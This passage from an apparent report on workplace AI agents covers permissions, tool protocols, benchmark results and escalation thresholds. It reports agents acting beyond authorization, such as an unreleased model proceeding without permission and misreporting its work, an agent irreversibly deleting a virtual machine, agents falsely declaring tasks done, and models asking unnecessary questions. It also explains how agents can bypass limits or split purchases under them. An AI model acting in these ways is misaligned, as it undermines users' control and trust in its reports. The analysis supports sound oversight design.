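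Models can also act without permission when no attacker is involved. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, via CNA), the model had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

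The model also sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. An audit log compiled from the agent's own reports would repeat those errors, which is a good reason for the database and the mail service to write the log themselves. These results come from OpenAI's internal tests of a model it never released to the public, so they are weak evidence of how often the agents that firms use today exceed their authority. They do show that a leading developer could not make a newer model dependable on this point in time for its launch.

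Limits enforced outside the agent also have weaknesses. The mail service correctly enforced its rule when it delivered the summary to Bob, but the rule was too vague. NIST adds that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential that lets it do more. A firm therefore has to revoke old credentials as well as issue new ones with narrow permissions.

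### What tight access costs

In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that a model has to stay within its scope but also avoid "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An agent that treats every refusal as final will leave a lot of work unfinished.

Refusals add up quickly over a long task. Suppose a report takes 40 steps, and each has a 2 percent chance of needing access that the agent lacks. If these chances are independent, the agent finishes without interruption only 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45 percent of the time. Cutting the chance to 0.5 percent per step raises that to about 82 percent. A firm may well grant broad access to achieve this, but it could instead find out which requests its systems refuse most often and allow the harmless ones.

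When an agent is denied access and can't work around the refusal, it asks a person for approval, and someone who gets many of these requests may stop reading them. NIST calls this *consent fatigue* and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login prompts that the person eventually approves one. People who click "allow" just to keep the work moving leave a record of approval but exercise little judgment. Very tight access can therefore be less safe than slightly looser access that produces a few requests worth reading.

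An agent can avoid some of these requests, because the access a task requires depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang have the agent look first for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has. It should ask for more access only if no such plan exists. For example, if Nadia's agent can analyse the invoices on the company's own computers, it doesn't need to ask whether it may send them to an outside service.

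The agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first. Nadia's agent might first read the database's column headings and the number of overdue invoices, then make one request for the 300 records it needs.

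## How do company systems limit what agents can do?

An agent may have every permission a task requires and still be unable to do it because the company's software tools are too limited. In the original version of WorkBench, the set of office tasks that Kim and colleagues also used, agents could not assign a new job to whoever had the fewest open tasks. They had permission to read the task board, but the search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff, so they couldn't count each person's tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) fixed the problem by raising the limit to 200 results.

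A program's interface can also block an agent. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that needed documents from ownCloud, a file-sharing program. A welcome message covered the page, and an agent that read pages as text got stuck because it failed to click the "x" to close the message. An agent that worked from images of the page had less trouble with the message but clicked the wrong things more often.

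### Three ways in

A programming interface lets other software send requests to a system in a fixed format. A connector is usually built on such an interface and presents each operation to the model as a named tool with a description. If a system has neither, the agent has to read the screen, click and type as an employee would.

| | Programming interface | Connector | Screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
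| What the agent does | Writes code that sends requests | Picks a tool and fills in its arguments | Reads pages, clicks and types |
| Typical failure | The request is malformed, or the interface lacks the operation | The tool is missing or hard to find | A pop-up or new layout gets in the way |
| Speed | Often one request per operation | The same, plus any search for the tool | Several pages per operation |
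| Finest practical limit | An operation, sometimes a record | A tool, or a value such as a maximum refund | Whatever the user's account can do |

A firm that writes its own connector can make the refund tool reject anything above €50, even if the refund system has no such limit. But an agent can bypass that limit if it also has a browser logged in as a manager. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) avoided this gap in its simulated company by tying the files and the tools to the same employee identity, so an agent had the same permissions whichever it used.

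*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared using a browser with calling tools through connectors on 175 tasks adapted from TheAgentCompany. Each of six models tried the tasks with a text browser, then with a search function that could find any of 18,505 tools, and then with only the few tools the researchers had marked as sufficient for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average cost per task for four of the models.

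| Model | Browser | Searching for tools | Given the right tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 40% ($2.20) | 42% ($0.85) | 45% ($0.66) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% ($14.58) | 39% ($7.29) | 48% ($7.17) |
| o3 | 23% ($1.17) | 37% ($0.83) | 41% ($0.65) |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% ($0.41) | 23% ($0.26) | 39% ($0.17) |

Every model was cheaper to run with the tools, largely because it no longer had to read whole web pages. The tools cut GPT-5's steps per task from 29 to 18, but o3 needed about 22 either way. The smallest model did slightly worse when it had to search than when it used the browser. A short list of tools is therefore one way to get both least privilege and good performance, provided that someone knows in advance which tools the task needs.

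Somebody also has to build the tools that agents use. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues could automatically convert the programming interfaces of three systems into tools, but ownCloud and Plane, a project-management program, had incomplete interfaces, so the researchers wrote the missing tools by hand. They gave ownCloud just 11, mostly for moving files in and out, and agents edited the spreadsheets with their own code. A firm with a twenty-year-old stock system would have to pay for similar work or let its agents operate the system through the screen.

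### One request through each protocol

Each connector used to link one agent product to one company system, so a firm with 10 products and 20 systems could need 200 connectors. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Each system needs one MCP server, a program that translates between the protocol and the system. Any agent product that supports MCP can use that server.

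Suppose a customer of a furniture maker wants 60 chairs instead of 40, and an agent has to change order 4471:

1. The agent's software asks the order system's MCP server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list with a description of each tool and its arguments. One of them, "change_quantity", takes an order number and a quantity.
3. The software adds the descriptions to the model's input, and the model produces a request to call "change_quantity" with 4471 and 60.
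4. The software sends the call to the server, with the agent's credential.
5. The server passes the request to the order system, which checks the permission and changes the record. The result goes back into the model's input.

A firm can stop an agent from cancelling orders by leaving the cancellation tool off the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label is only a hint, so the server or the order system has to enforce the limit.

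*Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, covers requests between agents. Before changing the order, the order agent may need to know whether the customer has enough credit, and the finance department may have its own agent for such questions, built by a different supplier:

1. The finance agent publishes an *agent card*, which gives its address, its skills and the way other agents must identify themselves.
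2. The order agent reads the card and sends a message asking whether the customer may have another €2,000 of credit.
3. The finance agent opens a task with its own identifier and marks it as "working".
4. If it needs to know the delivery date, it changes the task's status to "input required", and the order agent replies under the same identifier.
5. The finance agent returns its answer and marks the task as completed. It can also reject the task or report that it failed.

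The order agent can't access the finance agent's tools or records, which may sit behind a separate MCP server. It gets an answer without access to the ledger, but it can't check how the finance agent arrived at that answer.

### What the protocols leave open

Both protocols deliver messages in a form that the other side can process, but they don't ensure that two systems use a term in the same way. The order system may use "delivery date" for the day the chairs leave the warehouse, while finance uses it for the day the customer signs for them. An MCP server can check that the agent has supplied a valid date, but it can't detect that the agent copied the wrong one.

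Agents can also overwrite changes made by other agents or by people. Suppose the order agent reads a quantity of 40 at 10:00, a salesperson changes it to 50 at 10:01, and the agent sets it to 60 at 10:02 without noticing the change. To prevent this, the order system can number each version of a record and reject any change based on an old version. MCP can carry the rejection back to the agent, but it doesn't require the order system to check versions.

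*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 120-task test called AutoBuddy-Bench. The researchers had to leave up to seven tasks out of the score in each run because the agent had already changed the same records for another task.

Undoing a change is harder still when it involves several systems. A single database can group changes so that either all take effect or none do. An order system and a finance system from different suppliers seldom share such a mechanism, so developers have to write a reversing action for each step, such as a credit note that cancels an invoice. Some steps cannot be reversed. In one test in TheMCPCompany, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake, and nobody could recover it.

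### An order that reached only one system

Suppose the agent changes order 4471 to 60 chairs, at €100 each, and the order system confirms the change at 10:02. The agent then asks the finance system to invoice the customer for the extra €2,000. The finance system doesn't respond, and after 30 seconds the connector reports a timeout. The agent can't tell which row of this table describes what happened.

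| What happened in the finance system | If the agent sends the request again | If the agent changes the order back to 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request never arrived | One invoice, as intended | The records match, but the customer doesn't get the extra chairs |
| It created the invoice, but the reply was lost | Two invoices | An invoice for chairs that nobody will deliver |
| The request is waiting in a queue | Two invoices, once the queue clears | An invoice that appears later, for chairs that nobody will deliver |

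As with Nadia's emailed report, the agent can safely resend the identical request if the receiving system discards duplicates. Otherwise it should leave both records unchanged and tell a person, such as Omar in accounts. It should give him the order number, the old and new quantities, the time and the identifier of the invoice request, and explain that the result of that request is unknown. If the agent wrote "the invoice failed", Omar might create one by hand, and the customer could receive two invoices.

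Omar puts the 20 extra chairs on hold. When the finance system is running again, he checks the invoices and the queue for the request. If the invoice exists, he links it to the order and releases the chairs. If the request is in neither place, he issues the invoice himself and closes the agent's request so nobody sends it again.

The agent could do some of this checking itself if its connector had a tool for finding invoices. Many connectors may well lack one, because their builders were thinking about creating invoices. The agent would then be allowed to bill a customer but unable to check whether it already had.

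There is little test evidence on how agents handle this situation. MiniCorp's simulator carried out every approved action itself, and in the tests below the company's systems are usually running when an agent calls them.

### TheAgentCompany

TheAgentCompany simulates a small software company with its own code repository, shared files, project-management software and chat service. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks include preparing a software release, booking a meeting room and checking travel bills. The agent often has to ask a colleague for something missing from the instructions.

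Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth points. An agent's score is half the fraction of points it earned, plus 0.5 if it completed the whole task. An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 0.375, and one that completes the task scores 1.

The best agent in the first version, in December 2024, completed 24 percent of the tasks. It used Claude 3.5, according to Milsom's *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025). In the September 2025 revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30 percent. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports the most recent results, for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks through five interfaces. GPT-5.5 completed between 45 and 48 percent with three of the interfaces and about 25 percent with the other two.

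These figures don't form a clean trend, because the newest test used a different model to play the colleagues and GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then. But the gap between one model's results on different interfaces in the same month is as large as the whole improvement since 2024.

Some early failures were unrelated to software access. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat service, so it renamed a different user. This required both a bad decision by the model and a chat service that let the agent rename people.

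Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in a team of agents. The team completed 4 percent of the tasks, compared with 8.6 percent for a single agent. The team's main agent handed web browsing to a specialist, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent delegated the job again, the specialist often failed to resume where it had stopped. The two systems differed in other ways, so the division of work may not explain the whole gap.

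### Different views of one company

WorkWorlds tests agents that see exactly what one employee would see. Hua and Lian rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real firm, and defined six positions with different permissions. Two could each open 775 files. Industry experts then wrote eight tasks based on real events, with 72 criteria for judging the results.

Three agents did each task both with access to everything the employee could open and with only the files an expert had picked for that task, typically nine. The experiment took 192 runs.

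| | Employee's full view | Expert's selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed once it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

The extra files did no visible harm to agents that found the right ones. The difference came from agents that never opened the right files. But giving each agent only the files it seems to need can also make results worse. In one task, defending a validation, agents did worse with either expert's selection of files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out records the agents needed to make sense of the evidence.

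The estimate is rough because it comes from eight tasks at one company. The difference in criteria passed was 8.7 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 15.6. Each run had one agent in one position, so the experiment didn't test what happens when agents with different views have to agree on an answer.

### When nobody states the task

AutoBuddy-Bench gives an agent one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files for a particular day, without telling it what to do. The agent has to work out which requests the employee still needs to deal with and carry them out. A scoring program compares the company's records from before and after the agent's work, so an email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes, whatever the agent reports.

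Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each. Overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and models lost their points at different stages.

| Model | Tasks found | Score on the tasks it found | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half the tasks and took on about 71 requests per run addressed to colleagues. In a firm where each employee had such an agent, two agents would often do the same job. GPT-6.1 Sol found almost all the tasks, but in 41 percent of those it started, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked.

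The five strongest models lost about half their points on business systems such as sales, finance and customer support, which supplied about 40 percent of the tasks. They had full permission to make the changes. A common mistake was to treat two same-day requests about the same account as contradictory and ask which one to follow, although each called for a separate change. The test gives little or no credit for asking, which is harsh because a manager might prefer a question to a wrong entry in the accounts. But the questions were often unnecessary. On three tasks about a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts with the same records.

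### Is it the model or the system?

The best evidence comes from changing either the model or its tools and keeping the other fixed. In TheMCPCompany, giving the same models the right tools instead of a browser raised their average score by about 14 points. GPT-5-mini with the right tools completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-5 with a browser, at less than a tenth of the cost. The software that runs the model also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) added a component that tracks a task's progress, and an agent working through the screen then completed 12 of 34 long tasks, up from seven.

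The range of scores in AutoBuddy-Bench shows that changing the model while keeping the system fixed makes at least as much difference as changing the system. On WorkBench, where agents have 26 well-described tools and a small set of records, Claude Fable 5 completed 98 percent of the tasks in June 2026, compared with a best result of 43 percent in 2024. Some of the improvement came from repairs to the test, which alone raised GPT-4's score from 49 to 57 percent, and newer models may have seen the published answers in training. Even so, Styles and Miller's results suggest that the best models no longer struggle with simple, well-described operations.

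Agents may still struggle with long chains of operations in complicated systems. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave agents tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, through the same search function and connectors. The best models completed nine of ten single operations, such as deleting a named resource, but only one of seven larger jobs, such as repairing a broken application. They assumed the most common cause without checking it, or changed the access settings but not the application's code. A better connector wouldn't have corrected those decisions. However, all the models date from 2025, and seven jobs is a tiny sample.

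Whether a failure comes from the model or from its tools and instructions therefore seems to depend on the work. When an agent fails at a single, clearly described change, it makes sense to check the tool, the search function and the instructions first. Milsom's tests on finance tasks fit this. GPT-4o had more trouble finding files and saving results in the right place than with the arithmetic, and more specific instructions generally helped. When the job requires judgment across several systems, the model is a more likely cause.

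A firm can investigate an agent's failure by giving it the right files and tools and repeating the task. If the agent now succeeds, the firm should improve its search or connectors before paying for a stronger model. In WorkWorlds' full-view runs, the logs showed whether agents had read the necessary evidence in 272 failures, and in 175 of those they had not. Some of the 175 would have failed anyway, since agents that read the evidence still missed about one criterion in six.

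## When must a decision go to a person?

An agent may have the tools and access to place an order that the firm still wants a person to approve. Firms therefore set authorization thresholds, limits above which an agent needs approval. When a decision exceeds a threshold, the agent escalates it to a person, or to an agent with more authority, and waits for an answer.

### What a limit can depend on

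Money is the simplest basis for a limit, because every order has a price. US government staff, for example, can use a purchase card under simplified rules up to the "micro-purchase threshold", which rose to $15,000 in October 2025, according to GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment*. A firm can also set limits in other ways:

| Basis | Example of a rule | Where it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
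| Money | A person approves orders above $3,000 | A $40 part of the wrong grade can ruin a machine |
| Risk class | A person approves any change to bank details | Someone has to classify every action, including new ones |
| Reversibility | A person approves anything nobody can undo | Nobody can unsend an email, so the agent asks constantly |
| Confidence | The agent asks when it is less than 95% sure | Agents are often too sure |
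| Novelty | A person approves the first order from any supplier | A familiar supplier can send an unusual invoice |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes escalation from a *checkpoint*, a fixed step at which the agent always pauses, however good its work is. Escalation is conditional, so the agent can finish routine cases alone. But the paper warns that escalating too often or too vaguely erodes people's trust in the system.

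Software can check the price and the supplier's history against the firm's records, but a confidence estimate comes from the agent whose work is in question. Letting low confidence trigger an extra review is therefore safer than letting high confidence cancel a review that another rule requires.

An agent can also be unsure whether it is allowed to do something. For example, it may be sure it has found the right laptop but not know whether it can use the travel budget to buy it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has agents escalate in such cases, as well as when a rule prohibits the action or the action is irreversible.

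Buyers of agent software may not be able to set all these limits. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* advises them to ask vendors which transaction values need human approval and whether the customer can change the thresholds.

### From an approval table to a software rule

A *delegation-of-authority table* lists who may approve what, and up to which limit. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, gives an example for price discounts at a consumer-goods company:

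| Discount | Who approves it |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | Country commercial manager |
| Above 10% | Regional commercial director |
| Above 25% | Regional commercial director, with finance sign-off |

Suppose the company adds a row that lets an agent approve discounts of up to 5 percent. To enforce the limit, someone has to turn the row into a condition that software can check before each action. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service for this that AWS has sold since March 2026. A gateway intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against rules kept outside the agent's code. Staff can write a rule in ordinary language, and the service converts it to Cedar, a language for access policies.

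Converting a written requirement into a rule can introduce small errors. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may operate, with refunds limited to "$500 or less". The Cedar rule shown below that requirement permits amounts "< 500", so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A firm should test every rule with amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

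Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so a forgotten case leads to a refusal. But it can return only "allow" or "deny", and the discount table requires a third result, "ask the director". Developers have to build that step separately, along with a way to let the approved request through.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the rule can also use only the inputs of the current request and information about the user. If the agent enters a new price of $85, the rule can't work out the discount without the list price. The agent could enter that too, but if it entered $89 instead of the correct $100, a 15 percent discount would look like 4.5 percent. The pricing system should therefore look up the list price itself.

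### How high should the limit be?

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On average a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so the agent should escalate when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose the agent gets 2 percent of purchases wrong, an error wastes the whole price, the reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors, and a review costs $42. The limit is then 42 / (0.02 × 0.7) = $3,000. If the reviewer catches only 35 percent, the limit rises to $6,000.

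It may seem odd that a worse reviewer leads to a higher limit. The agent is no safer, but the review is worth less. For a $6,000 order, the average costs are:

| | No review | Reviewer catches 35% | Reviewer catches 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from remaining errors | $120 | $78 | $36 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $42 | $42 |
| Total | $120 | $120 | $78 |

A firm with a weak reviewer would therefore gain more from better reviews than from a higher limit.

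In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who catches every mistake. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 percent. For a $3,000 order and a $42 review, it is 98.6 percent. They also prove that expected cost rises if the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates that chance, because an overconfident agent lets too many errors through and an underconfident one asks for too many reviews.

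The formula assumes that large orders are no more likely to be wrong than small ones, that reviewers never reject a good order, and that every review costs the same. The last assumption fails when reviewers are overloaded. The law may also require a person to decide, whatever the formula gives.

The price can be a very poor guide to the loss. If the $40 part could ruin a $500,000 machine, even a 0.1 percent chance of that error justifies a review, because the review would prevent an average loss of $350. If a loss would bankrupt the firm, the firm should pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

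The chance of error is hard to measure as well. If a firm checks 200 purchases and finds four errors, its best estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 5 percent. The limit could then be between about $1,200 and $11,000. Rejection rates like MiniCorp's can't be used instead, because some of the rejected proposals may have been good.

Manipulation undermines the formula because the limit changes the chance of error. A fraudster who learns that people check only orders above $3,000 will send invoices for $2,900. The firm can have people check a random sample of orders below the limit too.

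### Twelve purchases below the limit

Suppose a firm requires a person to approve any order over $3,000. Twelve offices each ask a purchasing agent for equipment, and the agent places twelve orders of $2,900. The firm then spends $34,800 without anyone's approval. The agent may have handled the requests one at a time, without trying to avoid a review.

By the formula, it was right to let each order through without review, because a review would have cost $42 and prevented an average loss of $40.60. But if a person could check all twelve orders together for about $42, that single review would prevent an average loss of $487. The orders may also share a mistake, such as an incompatible model, and the firm could then lose the full $34,800 at once.

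Firms and governments have long had this problem with human buyers. *Split Purchases*, a US Army rule for purchase cards, prohibits the "intentional breaking down of a known requirement" to stay within a limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. A buyer can therefore treat each purchase separately when buying as needs arise, but has to add up all of a day's requests when buying once a day.

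Under that rule, the twelve orders would be one requirement if all the requests were already in the agent's queue when it placed the first order. If the requests arrived a week apart, the orders would be twelve separate requirements. An agent's intent is hard to establish, but it is easy to look up when the requests arrived. When several agents share the work, the firm should count all the requests it has received, because each agent may have read only a few.

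A Cedar rule can't do this by itself, because it has no information about earlier purchases. The firm also needs software that keeps a running total and checks it against a cumulative limit. The agent escalates when *S* + *x* > *B*, where *S* is what the firm has spent in the past 30 days, *x* is the new order and *B* is the cumulative limit. With a limit of $10,000, the first three orders pass because they total $8,700. The fourth would bring the total to $11,600, so it goes to a person.

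Whether a spending limit sends a purchase to a person depends on which purchases the firm adds together, and over what period. Separate totals for each agent or each supplier miss orders spread across several agents or suppliers. A single total for the whole firm catches both, but unrelated orders will soon use up the limit. If the limit applies per calendar month, an agent could stay under it by placing three orders on the 31st and three more on the 1st.

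AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a simple version of a cumulative limit. A payment session has an expiry time and can have a budget, and the service rejects further payments once the session expires or the budget is spent. These limits apply to a single session, so the firm also has to control how many sessions its agents can open.

The same problem arises when no money is involved. A firm may let an agent read confidential files and email people outside the company, but not want it to email outsiders after reading those files. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines handle such sequences badly because they evaluate each request independently.

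### How well does confidence predict errors?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agent had less information. These differences were not always significant. The estimates were closest to the real success rates when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs.

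*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in all three methods it tested. It suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to rather than criticize it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking cases. If reviewers have time for only 20 of 200 decisions, they can take the 20 with the lowest scores.

The formula needs an actual probability, though, so a firm has to compare the agent's past estimates with the results. Suppose the agent reported 95 percent confidence in each of 200 orders, and 170 were right. Its success rate at that level of confidence is 85 percent. For a new $1,000 order, the expected benefit of a review is $35 using the agent's estimate, less than the $42 cost, but $105 using its past success rate. The firm can make this correction only if it has records of similar cases, so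 a separate rule for new kinds of cases is still useful.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They inferred each model's confidence from its behavior instead of asking for a number. First they told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the case, and recorded how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy. Then they withheld the rule's accuracy and worked out what accuracy the model seemed to be assuming.

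The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of online comment. A firm that checked only the average would have missed both errors, because the model's overall implied accuracy was 80 percent and its actual accuracy was 78 percent.

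Models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they acted alone. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Switching models can therefore send far more or far fewer decisions to a firm's staff, even if the firm's instructions stay the same. In AutoBuddy-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol often stopped to ask, unlike Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that newer models still differ in this way.

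When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right almost every time after they trained it on worked calculations.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt still contained the accuracy for each case. When the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time at the same four-to-one cost. It had learned the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do, but not how to recognize its own errors. The tasks were also simpler than most purchases because they were yes-or-no predictions with known costs.

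### Designs for stopping and waiting

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes that an agent escalate a decision to a person if any of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone.

The rule is easy to program, but it considers confidence and cost separately. Suppose the firm sets the thresholds at 95 percent and $3,000, and can return what it buys. With the same reviewer as before, who costs $42 and catches 70 percent of errors, the rule gets both of these orders wrong:

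| Order | Chance of error | Roitman's rule | Average loss a review prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,900 | 4% | The agent decides | $81 |
| $100 | 10% | A person decides | $7 |

Roitman also lists purchases among the irreversible actions that a person must confirm. Taken literally, this would send every purchase to a person, regardless of the spending limit. A firm that wants agents to buy small items without confirmation has to count some purchases as reversible, such as those it can return within two weeks.

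Besides allowing or refusing an action, a control system in Tallam's architecture can escalate the decision to an approver, pause the agent, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. The approver can respond to an escalated decision with the other operations, for example by cutting an order from 60 laptops to 40.

The system has to store enough information for the agent to continue after the wait. Tallam lists what to keep at each of seven points in the agent's work, three of which matter most for a purchase:

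| Where the agent stops | What the system stores | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the plan | The plan, its inputs, and who delegated the authority | Buy 60 laptops from the cheapest approved supplier, for the sales manager |
| Filling in the request | The proposed values and where they came from | 60 from the manager's email, the price from a quote |
| About to send | The complete request, an identifier to prevent duplicates, and a checkpoint to return to | The finished order |

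Stopping the agent early gives the approver more choice, because the agent has not yet settled on a supplier. Tallam regards the planning stage as the most powerful point to intervene, but notes that most current agent software provides little support for doing so. Once the order has gone out, the firm can only try to cancel it. The architecture requires explicit authorization for irreversible actions.

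The approver needs less information than the system. *Think Before You Act* recommends sending the approver a message with the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is allowed. For the laptops, the approver would also want to know when the quote expires.

Tallam's definitions give "pause" an optional time limit and "defer" a deadline, but "escalate" has neither. An agent that escalates could therefore wait forever, like the early Friday agents in Electric Elves. A firm has to decide what happens when nobody answers. An unanswered purchase request can usually lapse, as long as the agent tells the person who made it. But in the duplicate-invoice case, the second payment goes out on Friday if nobody replies, so the firm might authorize the agent to hold it temporarily.

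Neither design comes with evidence that escalation works well in practice. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which made decisions in microseconds, but left testing the full system with live agents for future work.

### When the written approver isn't the real one

Software sends an escalated decision to the person named in the approval table, but someone else may make the decision in practice. In Shariff's discount example, a newly promoted regional director has the written authority, but sales staff still take difficult cases to the former director. The pricing system may also still list the former director and so block the new one. For urgent deals, managers approve the discount by email and fill in the official record afterwards, so the record shows the wrong order of events.

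People may disagree about whether a discount crosses the limit. Sales may calculate it from the list price, and finance from the lower net price after standard terms. A reduction of $9.50 is 9.5 percent of a $100 list price but 10.6 percent of a $90 net price, so it needs the director's approval only by finance's calculation.

Shariff invented this example, but each part reflects a common pattern. Shariff also proposes a score for the gap between written and actual authority, based on past decisions, records of who contacts whom, and interviews, but has not yet tested it.

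Shariff also suggests that an agent should escalate to a person when the score shows a large gap. But a large gap also makes it unclear which person to ask, and the score doesn't resolve that. It also doesn't show whether the firm should change the table or the practice. The firm might want to give the previous director formal authority again, or it might want the sales staff to stop asking that director.

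Until the firm decides, the agent should follow the written table. If it accepted informal claims about who is in charge, anyone could redirect its approvals, much as a reporter did with forged board minutes in Anthropic's shop experiment. Before a firm turns its table into software, it could check who actually agreed to each of its last 50 discounts above 10 percent.

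## What happens when many agents need the same person?

The formula for authorization thresholds assigns a fixed cost to each review, which is reasonable for a single agent. When twenty agents share a supervisor, each question also delays the others. Suppose each agent asks one question an hour on average, and an answer takes about three minutes. If questions arrive at random and *n* agents keep asking at that rate, the average time from question to answer is about 3 / (1 − 0.05*n*) minutes. That is just over three minutes for one agent, six for ten agents and 30 for eighteen. Twenty agents need 60 minutes of answers every hour, so the backlog grows without limit.

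A single agent would be right to ask a person whenever a three-minute wait is better than finding the answer itself. If eighteen agents sharing that person followed the same rule, they would ask too often. Companies can adjust for this by hand. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. The agents then decide more cases alone, even though those cases are no safer to decide without a person.

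### Search, work or ask

Wang and colleagues modelled the problem in October 2026. In their running example, several agents each handle a purchase for the same manager, and each lacks one specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Records of earlier orders may contain it. In each period, an agent can search the records, continue work that doesn't need the missing information, or wait.

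An agent can also send the manager a question, which takes none of the agent's time. The question stays open while the agent works or searches, and the agent withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central controller tries to minimize the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

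Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ].

The bottom line is the chance that *k* searches in a row fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they all missed it. With *p* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.5:

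| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the records contain the answer | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Chance that the next search succeeds | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The fifth search is as thorough as the first. It is less promising only because four failures suggest that there is nothing to find.

### When one agent should stop searching

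An agent with no other work left needs to count only its failed searches. Wang and colleagues prove that it can follow two thresholds, one number of failures after which it should ask and another after which it should stop searching while its question waits.

While the question waits and the manager is away, another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*h* + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

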